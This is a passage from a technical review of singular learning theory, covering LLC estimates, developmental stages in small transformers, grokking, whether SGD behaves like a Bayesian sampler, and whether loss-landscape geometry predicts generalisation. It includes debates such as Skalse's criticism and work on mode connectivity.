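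They therefore built a benchmark from deep linear networks, where the same architecture can have solutions with different known LLCs. This tests whether a sampler can detect differences in degeneracy alone. They compared five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters. The best was a version of SGLD that uses RMSProp, which scales the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. This makes sense if the main difficulty is that steep and shallow directions need different step sizes.

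Estimates for ordinary image classifiers and language models can't be checked this way because their true LLCs are unknown. Lau and colleagues therefore recommend comparing estimates only between similar networks, with the same sampler settings. When they compared ResNet18 image classifiers this way, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower estimated LLC and better test accuracy. But as with sharpness, the training settings could have affected both without the LLC affecting accuracy.

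### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues used the estimator to follow a two-layer transformer language model with about 3.4 million parameters through training. Each layer had eight attention heads, which let the model draw on earlier words when it predicts the next one. They used a model with only attention layers because researchers had already studied how such models develop. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a large collection of text.

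Hoogland and colleagues ran the sampler 20 times for 200 steps at each saved checkpoint. This took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 6 hours to train the model. They smoothed the resulting curve and looked for plateaus, where the LLC briefly stopped changing. These plateaus divided training into five stages, and they looked for changes in the model that coincided with the stages.

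| Stage | Training steps | Change in behaviour | Change inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one | Information about word position still has almost no effect |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens | Starts to use position; heads in the two layers begin to work together |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | No separate change reported | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
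| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Makes better use of text earlier in the passage | Two second-layer heads become induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found | No significant change found |

The clearest match was at the end of LM1. Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training data. The predictions were closest to these frequencies around step 900, near the first plateau, and then moved away as the model learned to use more of the text. Removing positional information made almost no difference before that plateau but worsened the predictions after it.

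During LM3 and LM4, the model forms an induction circuit, which continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the circuit raises the probability of B. A head in the first layer records which token came before each position. An induction head in the second layer then finds the position that followed the earlier A and copies the token there. After this circuit formed, the model became better at completing the unusual surname "Dursley" once the name had appeared in a passage. The gap between how well it predicted the 500th token of a passage and how well it predicted the 50th also grew, in favor of the 500th.

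Heads in the two layers started to work together during LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's output measurably changed. So even in this unusually well-understood model, the parts of a new ability began to form before behavioural tests could detect it.

The stages were fairly reproducible. Hoogland and colleagues trained the model from five random seeds, and LM1 to LM4 appeared every time, although LM5 split into further stages in three runs. A one-layer model learned word pairs and began to use position at the same step, 900, which was its second plateau. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate why its LLC had fallen between steps 400 and 900, so not every plateau has a known corresponding event.

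The LLC also fell during LM3, while the first half of the induction circuit was forming. In the standard account of internal model selection, more data shifts the posterior towards solutions with lower loss and *higher* LLC. A fall in the LLC can also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues had no full explanation for the fall during LM3.

It is hard to say how much the agreement between plateaus and events proves, partly because the position of a plateau depends on the smoothing, the checkpoint spacing, the use of a logarithmic time scale and the threshold for a zero slope. Hoogland and colleagues also found the plateaus first and then searched for events to explain them, including events that earlier researchers had described in similar models. This is weaker evidence than using the LLC alone to predict what a model is about to learn. They report that in a second transformer,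 trained on regression problems, curvature did not reveal three of the four stage boundaries. But they had used the LLC to define those boundaries, so this comparison was bound to favour it.

The title of the 2024 preprint said that degeneracy "drives" development. The published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), drops that word and describes the results as "suggestive evidence" that the two are linked. The weaker wording seems right, because the formation of a new circuit could change the LLC without the LLC having caused it.

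In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) sampled around the trained parameters of a 15-million-parameter transformer and measured how the samples responded to changes in its data. They used these measurements to predict which data would help the model learn a pattern faster, then confirmed the prediction by retraining it. They measured a different quantity from the LLC, but it depends on the same kind of sampling.

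### The LLC of a single attention head

An LLC for the whole network doesn't identify which part of the network has changed. Wang and other researchers therefore developed refined versions of the LLC and used them to study how attention heads differentiate and specialise. To restrict the LLC to one head, we freeze every other weight at its trained value and let the sampler change only that head's weights. The result measures how precisely the rest of the network constrains that head. Researchers can also compute the loss on a different dataset, such as one kind of text, to see how precisely that dataset constrains the weights.

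The restricted LLCs of a network's parts need not add up to the LLC of the whole network. In the network abx at (1, 1), freezing b leaves a loss of ½(a − 1)², so the restricted LLC of a is 1/2. The restricted LLC of b is also 1/2, but the LLC of the whole network is 1/2 rather than 1, because a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other when both can move. Similarly, two attention heads that can compensate for each other could each look tightly constrained when the other is frozen.

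### The LLC and compressibility

Compression offers an indirect check on LLC estimates in models too large for exact calculation. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that flat minima take fewer bits to describe, and the same should hold for degenerate minima. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) makes this connection between degeneracy and compression precise for an idealised code.

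In this code, a sender first transmits a description of a model and then uses the model to encode n pieces of data. Both sides agree beforehand on a finite list of models fine enough to include a close approximation to any model the network can represent. The sender gives shorter descriptions to models that take up more volume in parameter space. Describing a model to within a tolerance ε then takes about log(1/V(ε)), where V(ε) is its share of the volume. A finer tolerance makes the data cheaper to encode but the model more expensive to describe, and the best choice is a tolerance of about 1/n. The total excess over the shortest possible code for the data is

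λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where m is the multiplicity. These are the same complexity terms as in the free energy. For the linear network with ten matrices and λ = 5,000, the first term comes to about 100,000 bits with a million examples, or roughly one bit per weight. Halving an already small tolerance adds about 5,000 bits.

The theorem assumes independent data that the model can match exactly. It also applies to a code designed around volumes in parameter space, whereas practical methods compress the weights more crudely, for example by rounding each weight to fewer bits (quantisation) or replacing a large weight matrix with a product of smaller ones (factorisation).

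Urdshals and colleagues tested whether the connection holds for these methods in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. At checkpoints throughout training, they measured how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a fixed amount. Models with higher estimated LLCs were generally less compressible. For quantisation, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training.

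The correlation between compressibility and the estimated LLC supports the use of LLC estimates in models about seventy times larger than the largest deep linear networks in the tests. But it can't confirm the estimates exactly, because the loss increase from rounding also depends on curvature, which the LLC doesn't measure. The same small error in the weight b raises the loss a hundred times as much at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), although both points have the same LLC. Compressibility and the estimated LLC also change during training, so a shared trend could account for some of the correlation.

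A low LLC doesn't necessarily mean that the network computes a simple function. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 and output w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is a simple function, such as copying the input, and f₂ is a table of random answers. If f₁ is correct, the solution is w = 1 and the LLC is 1/2. If f₂ is correct, the solution is w = 0 and the LLC is only 1/16, because w⁸ barely changes near zero. By this measure, the random table is simpler. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and suspect that the LLC reflects simplicity more faithfully in real networks, but they have not shown that it does.

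### Measuring one direction at a time

In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) objects that the standard estimator needs tuning for each model and returns only one number. The estimator doesn't show where in the network the degeneracy is or separate the multiplicity from the LLC. He proposes measuring degenerate directions one at a time, without random sampling.

The method first finds a direction in which the Fisher information is zero at the trained parameters, so a very small move along it hardly changes the model's output. It then moves a distance t along that direction and measures how fast the Fisher information grows. If the loss rises as t^(2k), the Fisher information grows as t^(2(k−1)), and the slope of a log-log plot gives k. The learning coefficient for that direction is 1/(2k). For a loss of w⁴, k is 2 and the coefficient is 1/4, which agrees with the volume calculation.

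In one block of a transformer, where the theory gives k = 2, Shirodkar measured 1.95 along a direction that combined many weights. Moving along a single weight gave a misleading 1.26. If the Fisher information stays at zero all the way along a direction, that direction is an exact symmetry of the network, such as adding the same amount to all of a classifier's output scores, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. Curved symmetries are harder to recognise. The curve ab = 1 bends away from its tangent at (1, 1), so the Fisher information along that tangent grows as t², just as it would if k were really 2. Shirodkar therefore also uses the size of the Fisher information to distinguish curved symmetries from directions where k is really 2.

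Knowing k for every direction is not enough to calculate the LLC of the whole network. The coefficients add if the directions are independent, as in the loss a² + b², where the total is 1. If the solutions cross, as in a²b², the LLC is the smallest coefficient, 1/2. The method also requires a clear degenerate direction to have formed. Shirodkar found that standard optimisers can leave a deep network's degeneracy too diffuse to assign a value of k.

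## Whether gradient descent selects what the Bayesian theory predicts

The free energy formula describes a posterior for a dataset of a given size, whereas training updates a single set of parameters step by step, often using the same examples many times. The formula applies to a trained network only if training is somehow connected to the posterior.

Researchers have proposed two connections between gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior. The bridging hypothesis is that a network at training step t should resemble a draw from the posterior for some number of examples n, and that n should grow with t. The sampler hypothesis is that, for a fixed dataset, the finished network can be treated as a random draw from that dataset's posterior. Evidence for one hypothesis does not necessarily support the other.

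### Matching training steps to sample size

The simplest way to choose n is to count the examples that training has used. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* does this by multiplying the batch size by the number of steps, so 10,000 steps with batches of 100 would give n = 1,000,000. This count makes sense if every example is new, but less sense if training repeats examples. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues went through 1,000 examples 4,500 times. The count is then 4.5 million, although the posterior for that dataset has n = 1,000.

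A short calculation rules out the most literal version of the hypothesis. Take the loss ½x² + ¼y⁴, which is quadratic in x and degenerate in y, and run gradient descent from (1, 1) with a learning rate of 0.1. After 100 steps, x is about 0.00003 and y is about 0.22. With a uniform prior and n examples, the posterior has a typical width of 1/√n in x and 0.82/n^(1/4) in y. Matching x to its width requires more than a billion examples, while matching y requires about 210. No single n fits both, so the hypothesis can only be about which region a network occupies, not where it is within that region.

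Chen and colleagues hypothesize that whenever training moves from region A to region B, the posterior also shifts from A to B at some sample size. They call this the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*. The converse need not hold, because the posterior can shift between two regions separated by a high loss barrier that gradient descent may never cross.

A clear counterexample would be a network that moves from A to B when B has the lower loss, the lower LLC and no disadvantage in the smaller terms of the free energy. The posterior would then favour B at every sample size, so it would never switch from A to B. The hypothesis is hard to refute because researchers rarely know the smaller terms, which can favour A when n is small. There is also a problem of definition, because training often pauses near saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions. Levine notes that the theory needs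 a different quantity from the LLC there.

Studies of the hypothesis usually look for "opposing staircases", in which the loss drops in steps while the estimated LLC rises. Gradient descent can produce the falling staircase without any Bayesian mechanism. Levine retells an analysis of linear networks by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, in which the network learns several independent patterns linking inputs to outputs. In a two-layer network with small, balanced starting weights, the amount a that the network has learned of a pattern of strength s follows

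τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a time constant. Growth is slow while a is small, then rapid, then slow again as a approaches s. If τ = 1 and a starts at 0.001, the network has learned half of a pattern of strength 1 by time 3.5 and half of a pattern of strength 0.5 by time 6.2. The sample size doesn't appear in the equation, which uses the average loss over unlimited data.

With noise of variance 1, learning a pattern of strength s lowers the loss by ½s². If this also raises the complexity by Δλ, learning the pattern lowers the free energy once n/log n exceeds 2Δλ/s². If Δλ is 5 for each pattern, the posterior favors learning the stronger pattern from about 36 examples and the weaker one from about 215. Gradient descent also learns the stronger pattern first, so the order of learning is weak evidence for either account. The timing differs more, since halving the strength multiplies the training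 time gradient descent needs by 1.8 and the sample size the posterior needs by 6. Shrinking the starting weights also delays gradient descent, but has no effect on the posterior if the prior stays the same.

### Polygons

Chen and colleagues could compare the two kinds of learning directly in their small polygon-forming network. They drew ten datasets at each dataset size and recorded how often samples from the posterior formed each polygon. The posterior moved from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples, and the free energy formula had predicted a switch near 600. Their method of classifying the samples became unreliable below 400 examples.

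They then trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a four-cornered solution so that it would pass through several high-loss solutions. The loss fell in steps, and the estimated LLC rose at each step. In a second experiment, 400 runs started from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The loss in these runs also levelled off at values matching those of the solutions Chen and colleagues had calculated. The estimator gave negative values for the most degenerate solutions, so only the ranking of the estimates is usable there.

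The shared solutions are a real finding, but they don't show that SGD selects among them as the posterior does. Any method that follows the gradient will slow down where the gradient vanishes, which is also how Chen and colleagues explain the pauses. They add that transitions in the posterior and transitions in training need not be related.

The results for the transitions are mixed. Chen and colleagues list eight transitions they saw during training. Their analysis suggests that six have Bayesian antecedents and is inconclusive for the other two. But they never saw the best-supported Bayesian transition, from pentagon to hexagon, in SGD, even though 1,000 examples is well past the point where the posterior switches. Some runs instead went from the pentagon to the variant with one positive bias, although to leading order the posterior always gives the hexagon more weight than that variant.

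This outcome is compatible with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which only compares the region that training leaves with the region it enters. But it is much less encouraging for anyone trying to predict where training will end. Chen and colleagues suggest that the move to the hexagon may be possible but very unlikely at each step.

### A general solution that fades

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of eight numbers, and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights, called a task, are the same throughout a sequence, so the transformer can infer them from the earlier pairs. They drew each training task from a fixed list of M tasks.

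The transformer can solve the problem by memorising the list and working out which task it is facing, or by using ridge regression, a standard method that estimates any task from the pairs. Suppose x is a single number, the list contains only the slopes 1 and 3, and the first pair is x = 1, y = 2.6. With the noise level in the experiment, the memorising method estimates a slope of 3.0 and ridge regression estimates 2.3. Memorising is more accurate when the true slope is always 1 or 3, but it can never learn a new slope such as 2.6.

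With lists of up to 128 tasks, the networks ended near the memorising solution. With 362 or more, they ended near ridge regression. The interesting cases are the lists of 16 to 128 tasks. There the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again, as the networks gave up a general method for a specialised one. (Panwar and others had seen this earlier, so Carroll and colleagues were explaining a known effect.)

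The proposed explanation is a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising solution is more accurate on the training tasks, but as the number of tasks M grows, it should become more complex and its accuracy advantage should shrink. Training should therefore favour ridge regression, the simpler solution, at first, and for longer as M grows. Consistent with this, the estimated LLC of the memorising networks rose with M, and overtook that of ridge regression at about the value of M where the detour began. This is better evidence than a rising LLC in a single run, because it links a change in the data to a change in the path of training.

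The evidence has gaps, though. Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC only for finished networks, not for networks at the point in training when they were closest to ridge regression. To their surprise, the estimates also stopped rising above M = 32. Memorising is more accurate for any finite list, so the theory predicts that it will eventually replace ridge regression, however long the list is. But above the threshold, the networks never switched to memorising. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have lacked capacity, training time or the ability to keep adapting, or that training may differ from Bayesian selection in a way that matters here.

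A general solution can appear first just because the network learns it faster. For a related classification task, Carroll and colleagues cite a model by Nguyen and Reddy in which the network learns to use the examples in its input faster than it learns to memorise. To separate this explanation from the Bayesian one, researchers would need a case where the simpler solution is slower to learn.

### Grokking

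In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, performs badly on held-out examples for a long time, and then improves abruptly. The usual task is modular addition, or addition on a clock face with p hours. Grokking is a harder case for the bridging hypothesis because complexity seems to fall during the transition. The memorising and generalising solutions have nearly equal training loss, so the memorising one can have the lower free energy at first only because of its smaller terms.

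Cullen and colleagues therefore keep the dataset fixed and propose that SGD drifts slowly from a memorising basin to a generalising one that already has more posterior weight. In their main experiment, they trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 53, from 100 random seeds. The estimated LLC peaked, then fell as accuracy on held-out examples rose sharply, while training accuracy barely changed. The LLC estimates used only the training data, so their relationship to held-out accuracy was not built into the method.

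Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC, but these do not explain the measured decline. For this network, the formulas give at most 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for the generalising one, which is the wrong order. The two values aren't comparable, because the first formula treats the network's first layer as fixed and so omits most of the network's freedom to vary. Cullen and colleagues also caution that the second is a generic value, and real solutions may fall below it. During the transition, the LLC also adds little information beyond ordinary curvature, because the trace of the Hessian peaked and fell along with it. The two separated only afterwards, when the trace rose and the LLC continued to fall.

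Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, offer a competing explanation. The training examples and the held-back examples each define a region of low-loss parameters. In their account, grokking happens when these regions overlap only partly and the network's parameters enter the training region first and the overlap much later. By itself, this nearly restates that the network overfits and then stops overfitting, but it led them to an informative experiment.

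Tian and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 97, with half the examples held back. A random split produced grokking. They then changed only the split, so that a + b and b + a were always on the same side. Validation accuracy stayed low in all ten runs. When they relaxed the rule so that only about 70 per cent of such pairs stayed together, grokking gradually returned.

Under a random split, about 75 per cent of the sums appear in training in at least one order, compared with only 50 per cent under the new symmetric split. A network trained on the random split can therefore answer many of the held-back questions by learning that order doesn't matter. A Bayesian could reply that the posterior may favour memorising when the training set contains fewer distinct facts, so Tian and colleagues' result doesn't refute the basin account. But it shows that the size of the training set,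 the optimiser and the architecture together don't determine whether a network groks. A more decisive test would track the LLC under the symmetric split. If it peaked and declined there too, without any improvement on held-back examples, a falling LLC could not be a reliable sign of generalisation.

### A mouse in a grid

Reinforcement learning trains a network, called the policy, to choose actions that earn reward. It has no correct answers from which to compute a likelihood, so *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* replaces the loss with regret, which is how much less reward a policy is expected to earn than the best policy. It gives each parameter setting a weight proportional to its prior times e^(−nG), where G is the regret estimated from n recorded episodes. If old versions of the policy produced those episodes, the estimate reweights each episode by how likely the policy being evaluated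 is to take the same actions.

The paper proves a free energy formula for this posterior, with the same trade-off between nG and λ log n. The theorem requires that no episode can earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting position, which holds if actions have deterministic results and the network can represent a best policy. For minima that are not optimal, the theorem also requires a variance condition that must be checked case by case. The early stages of training involve such minima, so the theory's claims about them depend on this condition.

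The experiment used a mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was at a random location in 60 per cent of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. Training went through three phases, and the researchers estimated the LLC in each for 25 networks:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
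| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret fell sharply at each transition as the LLC rose. The researchers had predicted this from the theory, and the differences between phases are large compared with the spread. Within phase 3, the LLC then declined gradually even though the policy hardly changed, so the LLC also depends on how a network implements its behaviour.

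The timing also fits the theory, but again doesn't rule out other explanations. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ, so ten wasted moves reduce it by about 26 per cent when γ is 0.97 and about 10 per cent when it is 0.99. Because phase 1 loses less reward at the higher value, the free energy formula predicts a later transition. The networks did take longer to reach phase 2, and some skipped it. But a smaller loss of reward also produces a shallower slope, which would by itself slow gradient descent. The researchers leave the exact relation between their posterior and SGD as an open problem.

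### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

The sampler hypothesis has stronger direct support, though for a different quantity. In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) trained networks many times and counted how often they arrived at each function, meaning a particular set of answers on test inputs. They compared these frequencies with each function's Bayesian probability, which they estimated using Gaussian processes that approximate very wide networks. The two correlated closely across several architectures and datasets, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

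Gradient descent agrees exactly with the Bayesian prediction in one simple case, the side-by-side network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ trained only on x₁ = x₂ = 1 with correct answer 1. The slope of the loss is the same for both weights, so gradient descent changes their sum to 1 and leaves their difference unchanged. If the prior makes the weights independent standard normals, the difference has the same distribution in the posterior as in the prior, because the data constrain only the sum. So if the starting weights are drawn from that prior, the finished networks are exact samples from the noise-free posterior. If the starting weights are a tenth as large, the differences among the finished networks are also a tenth as large, and the networks no longer match the posterior.

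For the network abx, gradient descent only approximately matches the Bayesian posterior. With very small steps, gradient descent leaves a² − b² unchanged, so the starting weights determine where on the curve ab = 1 it stops. If the starting weights and the prior are both standard normal, one weight ends up more than four times the other in about 7 per cent of runs, compared with about 11 per cent under the posterior.

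Some theoretical work also connects gradient descent to Bayesian inference. Levine cites Khan and Rue, who derived SGD and many other optimisers as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. Cullen and colleagues rely on Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, who treated SGD with a constant learning rate as approximately sampling from a broadened posterior. The question for singular learning theory is whether such approximations hold at degenerate solutions, where the theory makes its distinctive predictions.

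Corlouer and Macé (2024) investigated this in *Degeneracies Are Sticky for SGD*, using landscapes with one or two parameters. SGD converged more slowly to more degenerate points. On partly degenerate sets of solutions, it escaped mainly along the non-degenerate directions, and it got stuck where every direction was degenerate. This happens because, in their models, the noise from random batches is proportional to the curvature near a critical point, so it fades where the landscape is flat. A Bayesian sampler such as SGLD instead adds the same amount of noise everywhere. The distribution of SGD's final positions sometimes differed from the posterior, depending on the learning rate and the kind of degeneracy.

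These toy results make larger experiments harder to interpret, because a low LLC at the end of training has at least two possible explanations. Degenerate solutions may occupy a large volume, as in the Bayesian account, or SGD may move too slowly to leave them, even when a better solution is nearby.

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to repair the correspondence by describing SGD as diffusion on a fractal landscape, which restricts where the parameters can go. They conclude that SGD is a Bayesian sampler modified by accessibility, and report that the way weights spread during training supports this. The modification is reasonable, but it makes the theory much less convenient, because accessibility depends on the routes that lead to a solution, whereas researchers can estimate the local volume around a solution from the finished network.

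### Path dependence

Training is path-dependent when early events, such as the choice of starting weights or the order of the examples, determine which solution it reaches. The volume around each solution then has little influence on the outcome.

Small early differences can also grow. Suppose each weight in the side-by-side network is replaced with a product of three equal weights, and the two products start at 0.02 and 0.01. The training data still contain only x₁ = x₂ = 1. A larger product now has a steeper slope and grows faster, so with small steps the products end at about 0.88 and 0.12. Their ratio has grown from two to about seven, and the network relies mostly on x₁. Nothing in the data favours x₁, and under a symmetric prior the posterior is symmetric between the two inputs. Over many random starts, half of the networks would rely mostly on x₂, so the symmetry correctly describes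 the collection of networks but doesn't predict which input any one of them will use.

When a developer trains only one large model, the result can depend heavily on chance, as the wide spread among McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned copies of BERT shows. This variation is consistent with the sampler hypothesis, since sampling from a broad posterior would also produce it. Path dependence would contradict the hypothesis if training often reached solutions with little posterior weight because they were close to where it started.

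Even an ideal Bayesian sampler can get stuck if it moves in small steps. To cross a barrier that raises the loss by h, it has to pass through parameters whose posterior density is lower by a factor of e^(nh). With h = 0.01 and 1,000 examples, this factor is about 22,000. With 10,000 examples it is e¹⁰⁰, so in practice the sampler will never cross. More data concentrates the posterior more strongly in one region, but it also makes moving between regions harder. If n grows during training, as in the bridging hypothesis, the network can switch regions most easily at the start, when there is the least evidence about which one is better.

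## Whether geometry predicts behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Even if training sampled perfectly from the Bayesian posterior, SLT's guarantees would cover only inputs from the training distribution, as PAC-Bayes bounds do. Alignment also depends on how a model behaves on inputs from outside that distribution.

Part of the guarantee still holds if the new inputs also occur in training. If deployment makes no kind of input more than C times as common as it was in training, the average error can't rise by more than a factor of C, because the error on a single input can't be negative. But if the expected error was 0.005 and C is 1,000, the bound becomes 5, which is useless for most purposes.

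No finite C exists for inputs that never occur in training. Suppose the weights of the side-by-side network, which is trained only on x₁ = x₂ = 1, have a standard normal prior. The posterior's predictions for the input (1, 0) settle at a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and more training examples don't narrow them.

Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs therefore also requires a link between the geometry around a solution and the function the network has learned. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that networks with equal training loss behave differently on other inputs because their internal algorithms differ. If they are right, geometry would be useful to the extent that it reflects those algorithms.

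### Skalse's criticism

Whether geometry predicts behaviour is disputed even for ordinary test data. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argues that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise. Of the functions a large network can use to fit its training data, many more fail on new data than succeed, so an explanation has to identify a bias towards the ones that succeed. For a Bayesian learner, this bias comes from the prior and from the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each parameter setting. SLT's main theorems hold for almost any prior and any sufficiently smooth map, so they apply to learners with bad biases as well as good ones.

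Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that computes a polynomial:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The only training example is x = 1, with correct answer 1. Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit it. He claimed that the theory favours complicated solutions here because moving in more directions in parameter space leaves them unchanged.

The example doesn't work as stated. One data point at x = 1 imposes a single smooth condition on the parameters, so λ is 1/2 at every solution. With enough inputs to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes 1/2 whether or not it is zero, so every polynomial has λ = 5/2. But the objection doesn't depend on this example, because Lau and colleagues' contrived one-weight model supports it. In that model, a random table gets a lower LLC than a simple function.

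Daniel Murfet replied that there were two questions. The first is how models with more parameters than they seem to need can generalise at all, given that classical formulas such as the BIC penalise every parameter. He thought SLT came close to answering this, apart from doubts about its technical assumptions and the gap between SGD and the posterior. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data, and he agreed that SLT was far from answering it. Skalse said that this was exactly his criticism, and that he had never found the first question very mysterious.

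Murfet still considered the theory useful for the harder question, which it reduces to why networks trained on natural data have a low loss, a low λ and a low singular fluctuation ν. He thought SLT was mainly valuable for understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and conceded that some popular accounts had led readers to expect more. A published summary of the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* still makes the stronger claim that SLT explains why networks generalise.

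Another commenter suggested how a low LLC and simplicity could go together in real networks. Suppose a network with three hidden units generated the data, and we fit the data with a network that has four. The spare unit can duplicate one of the others and share its output weight in any proportion, or it can have an output weight of zero, which leaves its input weights free. Simple data therefore leave more degenerate directions. The argument works if "simple" means "computable by a small network". Skalse asked whether this just assumes that the networks' bias suits the world.

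*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a separate forum comment, notes that in a network with many parameters, the error in SLT's approximation can be very large for any realistic number of examples. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* attributes the dispute partly to a gap between what people want from the theory and what it states.

Skalse's own explanation is that functions with short descriptions take up exponentially more of parameter space (very roughly, each extra bit of description halves a function's share), and that SGD samples roughly evenly from the parameters that fit the data. He had worked on this with Mingard and others, whose experiments compared SGD with Bayesian sampling. But by "generalisation" he mostly meant low test error, so his account also leaves open what happens when the inputs change, as in the coin game, where "move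 right" is a simple rule too.

### Volume as a measure of simplicity

If simple functions take up more parameter space, researchers could try to measure that space directly. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from a trained network and move its parameters in a straight line until its outputs have changed by a set amount, usually an average KL divergence of 0.01. The parameter settings within this limit form the network's neighbourhood, and the "local volume" is the probability that random starting weights would fall inside that neighbourhood.

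To estimate the volume, they pick random directions and search for the distance r to the edge in each. In N dimensions, the ordinary volume is proportional to the average of r^N. This average is very hard to estimate from a few directions, because almost all the volume can lie in directions that random sampling rarely finds. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with half its axes of length 1 and half of length 0.1 has 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ times the volume of the unit ball. But in a typical random direction r is about 0.14, which gives an estimate of 10⁻⁸⁵².

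Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flatter directions more often and correct for the extra sampling. They identify these directions from gradient information that Adam, a common optimiser, already stores. The estimator is never negative and is right on average, so it is very unlikely to be many orders of magnitude too high. This lets them treat larger estimates as more accurate.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability of drawing a network like the trained one from the distribution of starting weights is one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits needed to store each weight at ordinary precision. Either the volume estimate is still far too low, or the distribution of starting weights encodes trained weights inefficiently.

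The result most relevant to alignment came from "poisoned" image classifiers. Scherlis and Belrose trained a network with 3.4 million parameters to do well on its training images and badly on a separate set. This poisoned network ended up with a smaller local volume than a normally trained network, as they had predicted. They could detect the difference without the poisoned images, even on training images where the two networks behaved alike. But for much of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only at around step 30,000, when its performance on new images began to get much worse.

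This is evidence that the region around a solution can contain information about errors elsewhere. But the errors were on images of the same general kind, and someone with only one network has no normal version to compare it with. Scherlis and Belrose also say they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. In the side-by-side network, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have equal volumes by symmetry, so volume can't show which input the network relies on.

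### Paths between solutions

The path between two solutions may contain information that their surroundings do not. Two solutions are mode connected if they can be joined by a path along which the loss never rises above a straight-line interpolation between the losses at the two ends. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) asked in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* whether connected solutions use the same mechanisms. They call two models mechanistically similar if both are insensitive to the same changes in the input. For example, a model that recognises animals by shape is not mechanistically similar to one that relies on the background, because only the first is insensitive to a change of background.

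Lubana and colleagues added a small box to each picture in a standard image collection, whose position indicated the correct label. Networks trained on these pictures relied on the box, while networks trained without boxes were unaffected by it. Simple curved paths of low loss connected the two kinds of network, so a low-loss path doesn't imply a shared mechanism. Straight paths between them always crossed a barrier, even after the researchers renumbered the hidden units to match the networks as closely as possible.

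"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" conjectures that two networks use different mechanisms if a loss barrier remains on the straight path between them after allowing for symmetries of the architecture. The paper proves this for a simplified network with one hidden layer. It also cites work by Juneja and others, in which language models separated by barriers generalised differently on McCoy and colleagues' sentence-pair task.

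The two toy networks show the limits of the conjecture. On the straight line from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), the loss of the network abx rises to about 2 at the midpoint, although both ends compute the same function. This barrier comes from a rescaling symmetry, which Lubana and colleagues think is unlikely to matter for solutions found by SGD. In the side-by-side network, no barrier separates (1, 0) from (0, 1), although these two solutions rely on different inputs. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception for linear models. The absence of a barrier therefore doesn't prove that two models work alike.

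Lubana and colleagues also used barriers to change a model's mechanism. Ordinary fine-tuning on images without boxes usually left a network on the same side of any barrier and still reliant on the box. Their alternative, connectivity-based fine-tuning, rewards the network for putting a barrier between itself and its old solution, and for representing images with and without boxes similarly. The table gives the accuracy of networks that had seen boxes in 60 per cent of their original training images and then trained on 2,500 images without them:

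| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the correct position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Correct box, but a different picture | 83.4% | 8.75% |

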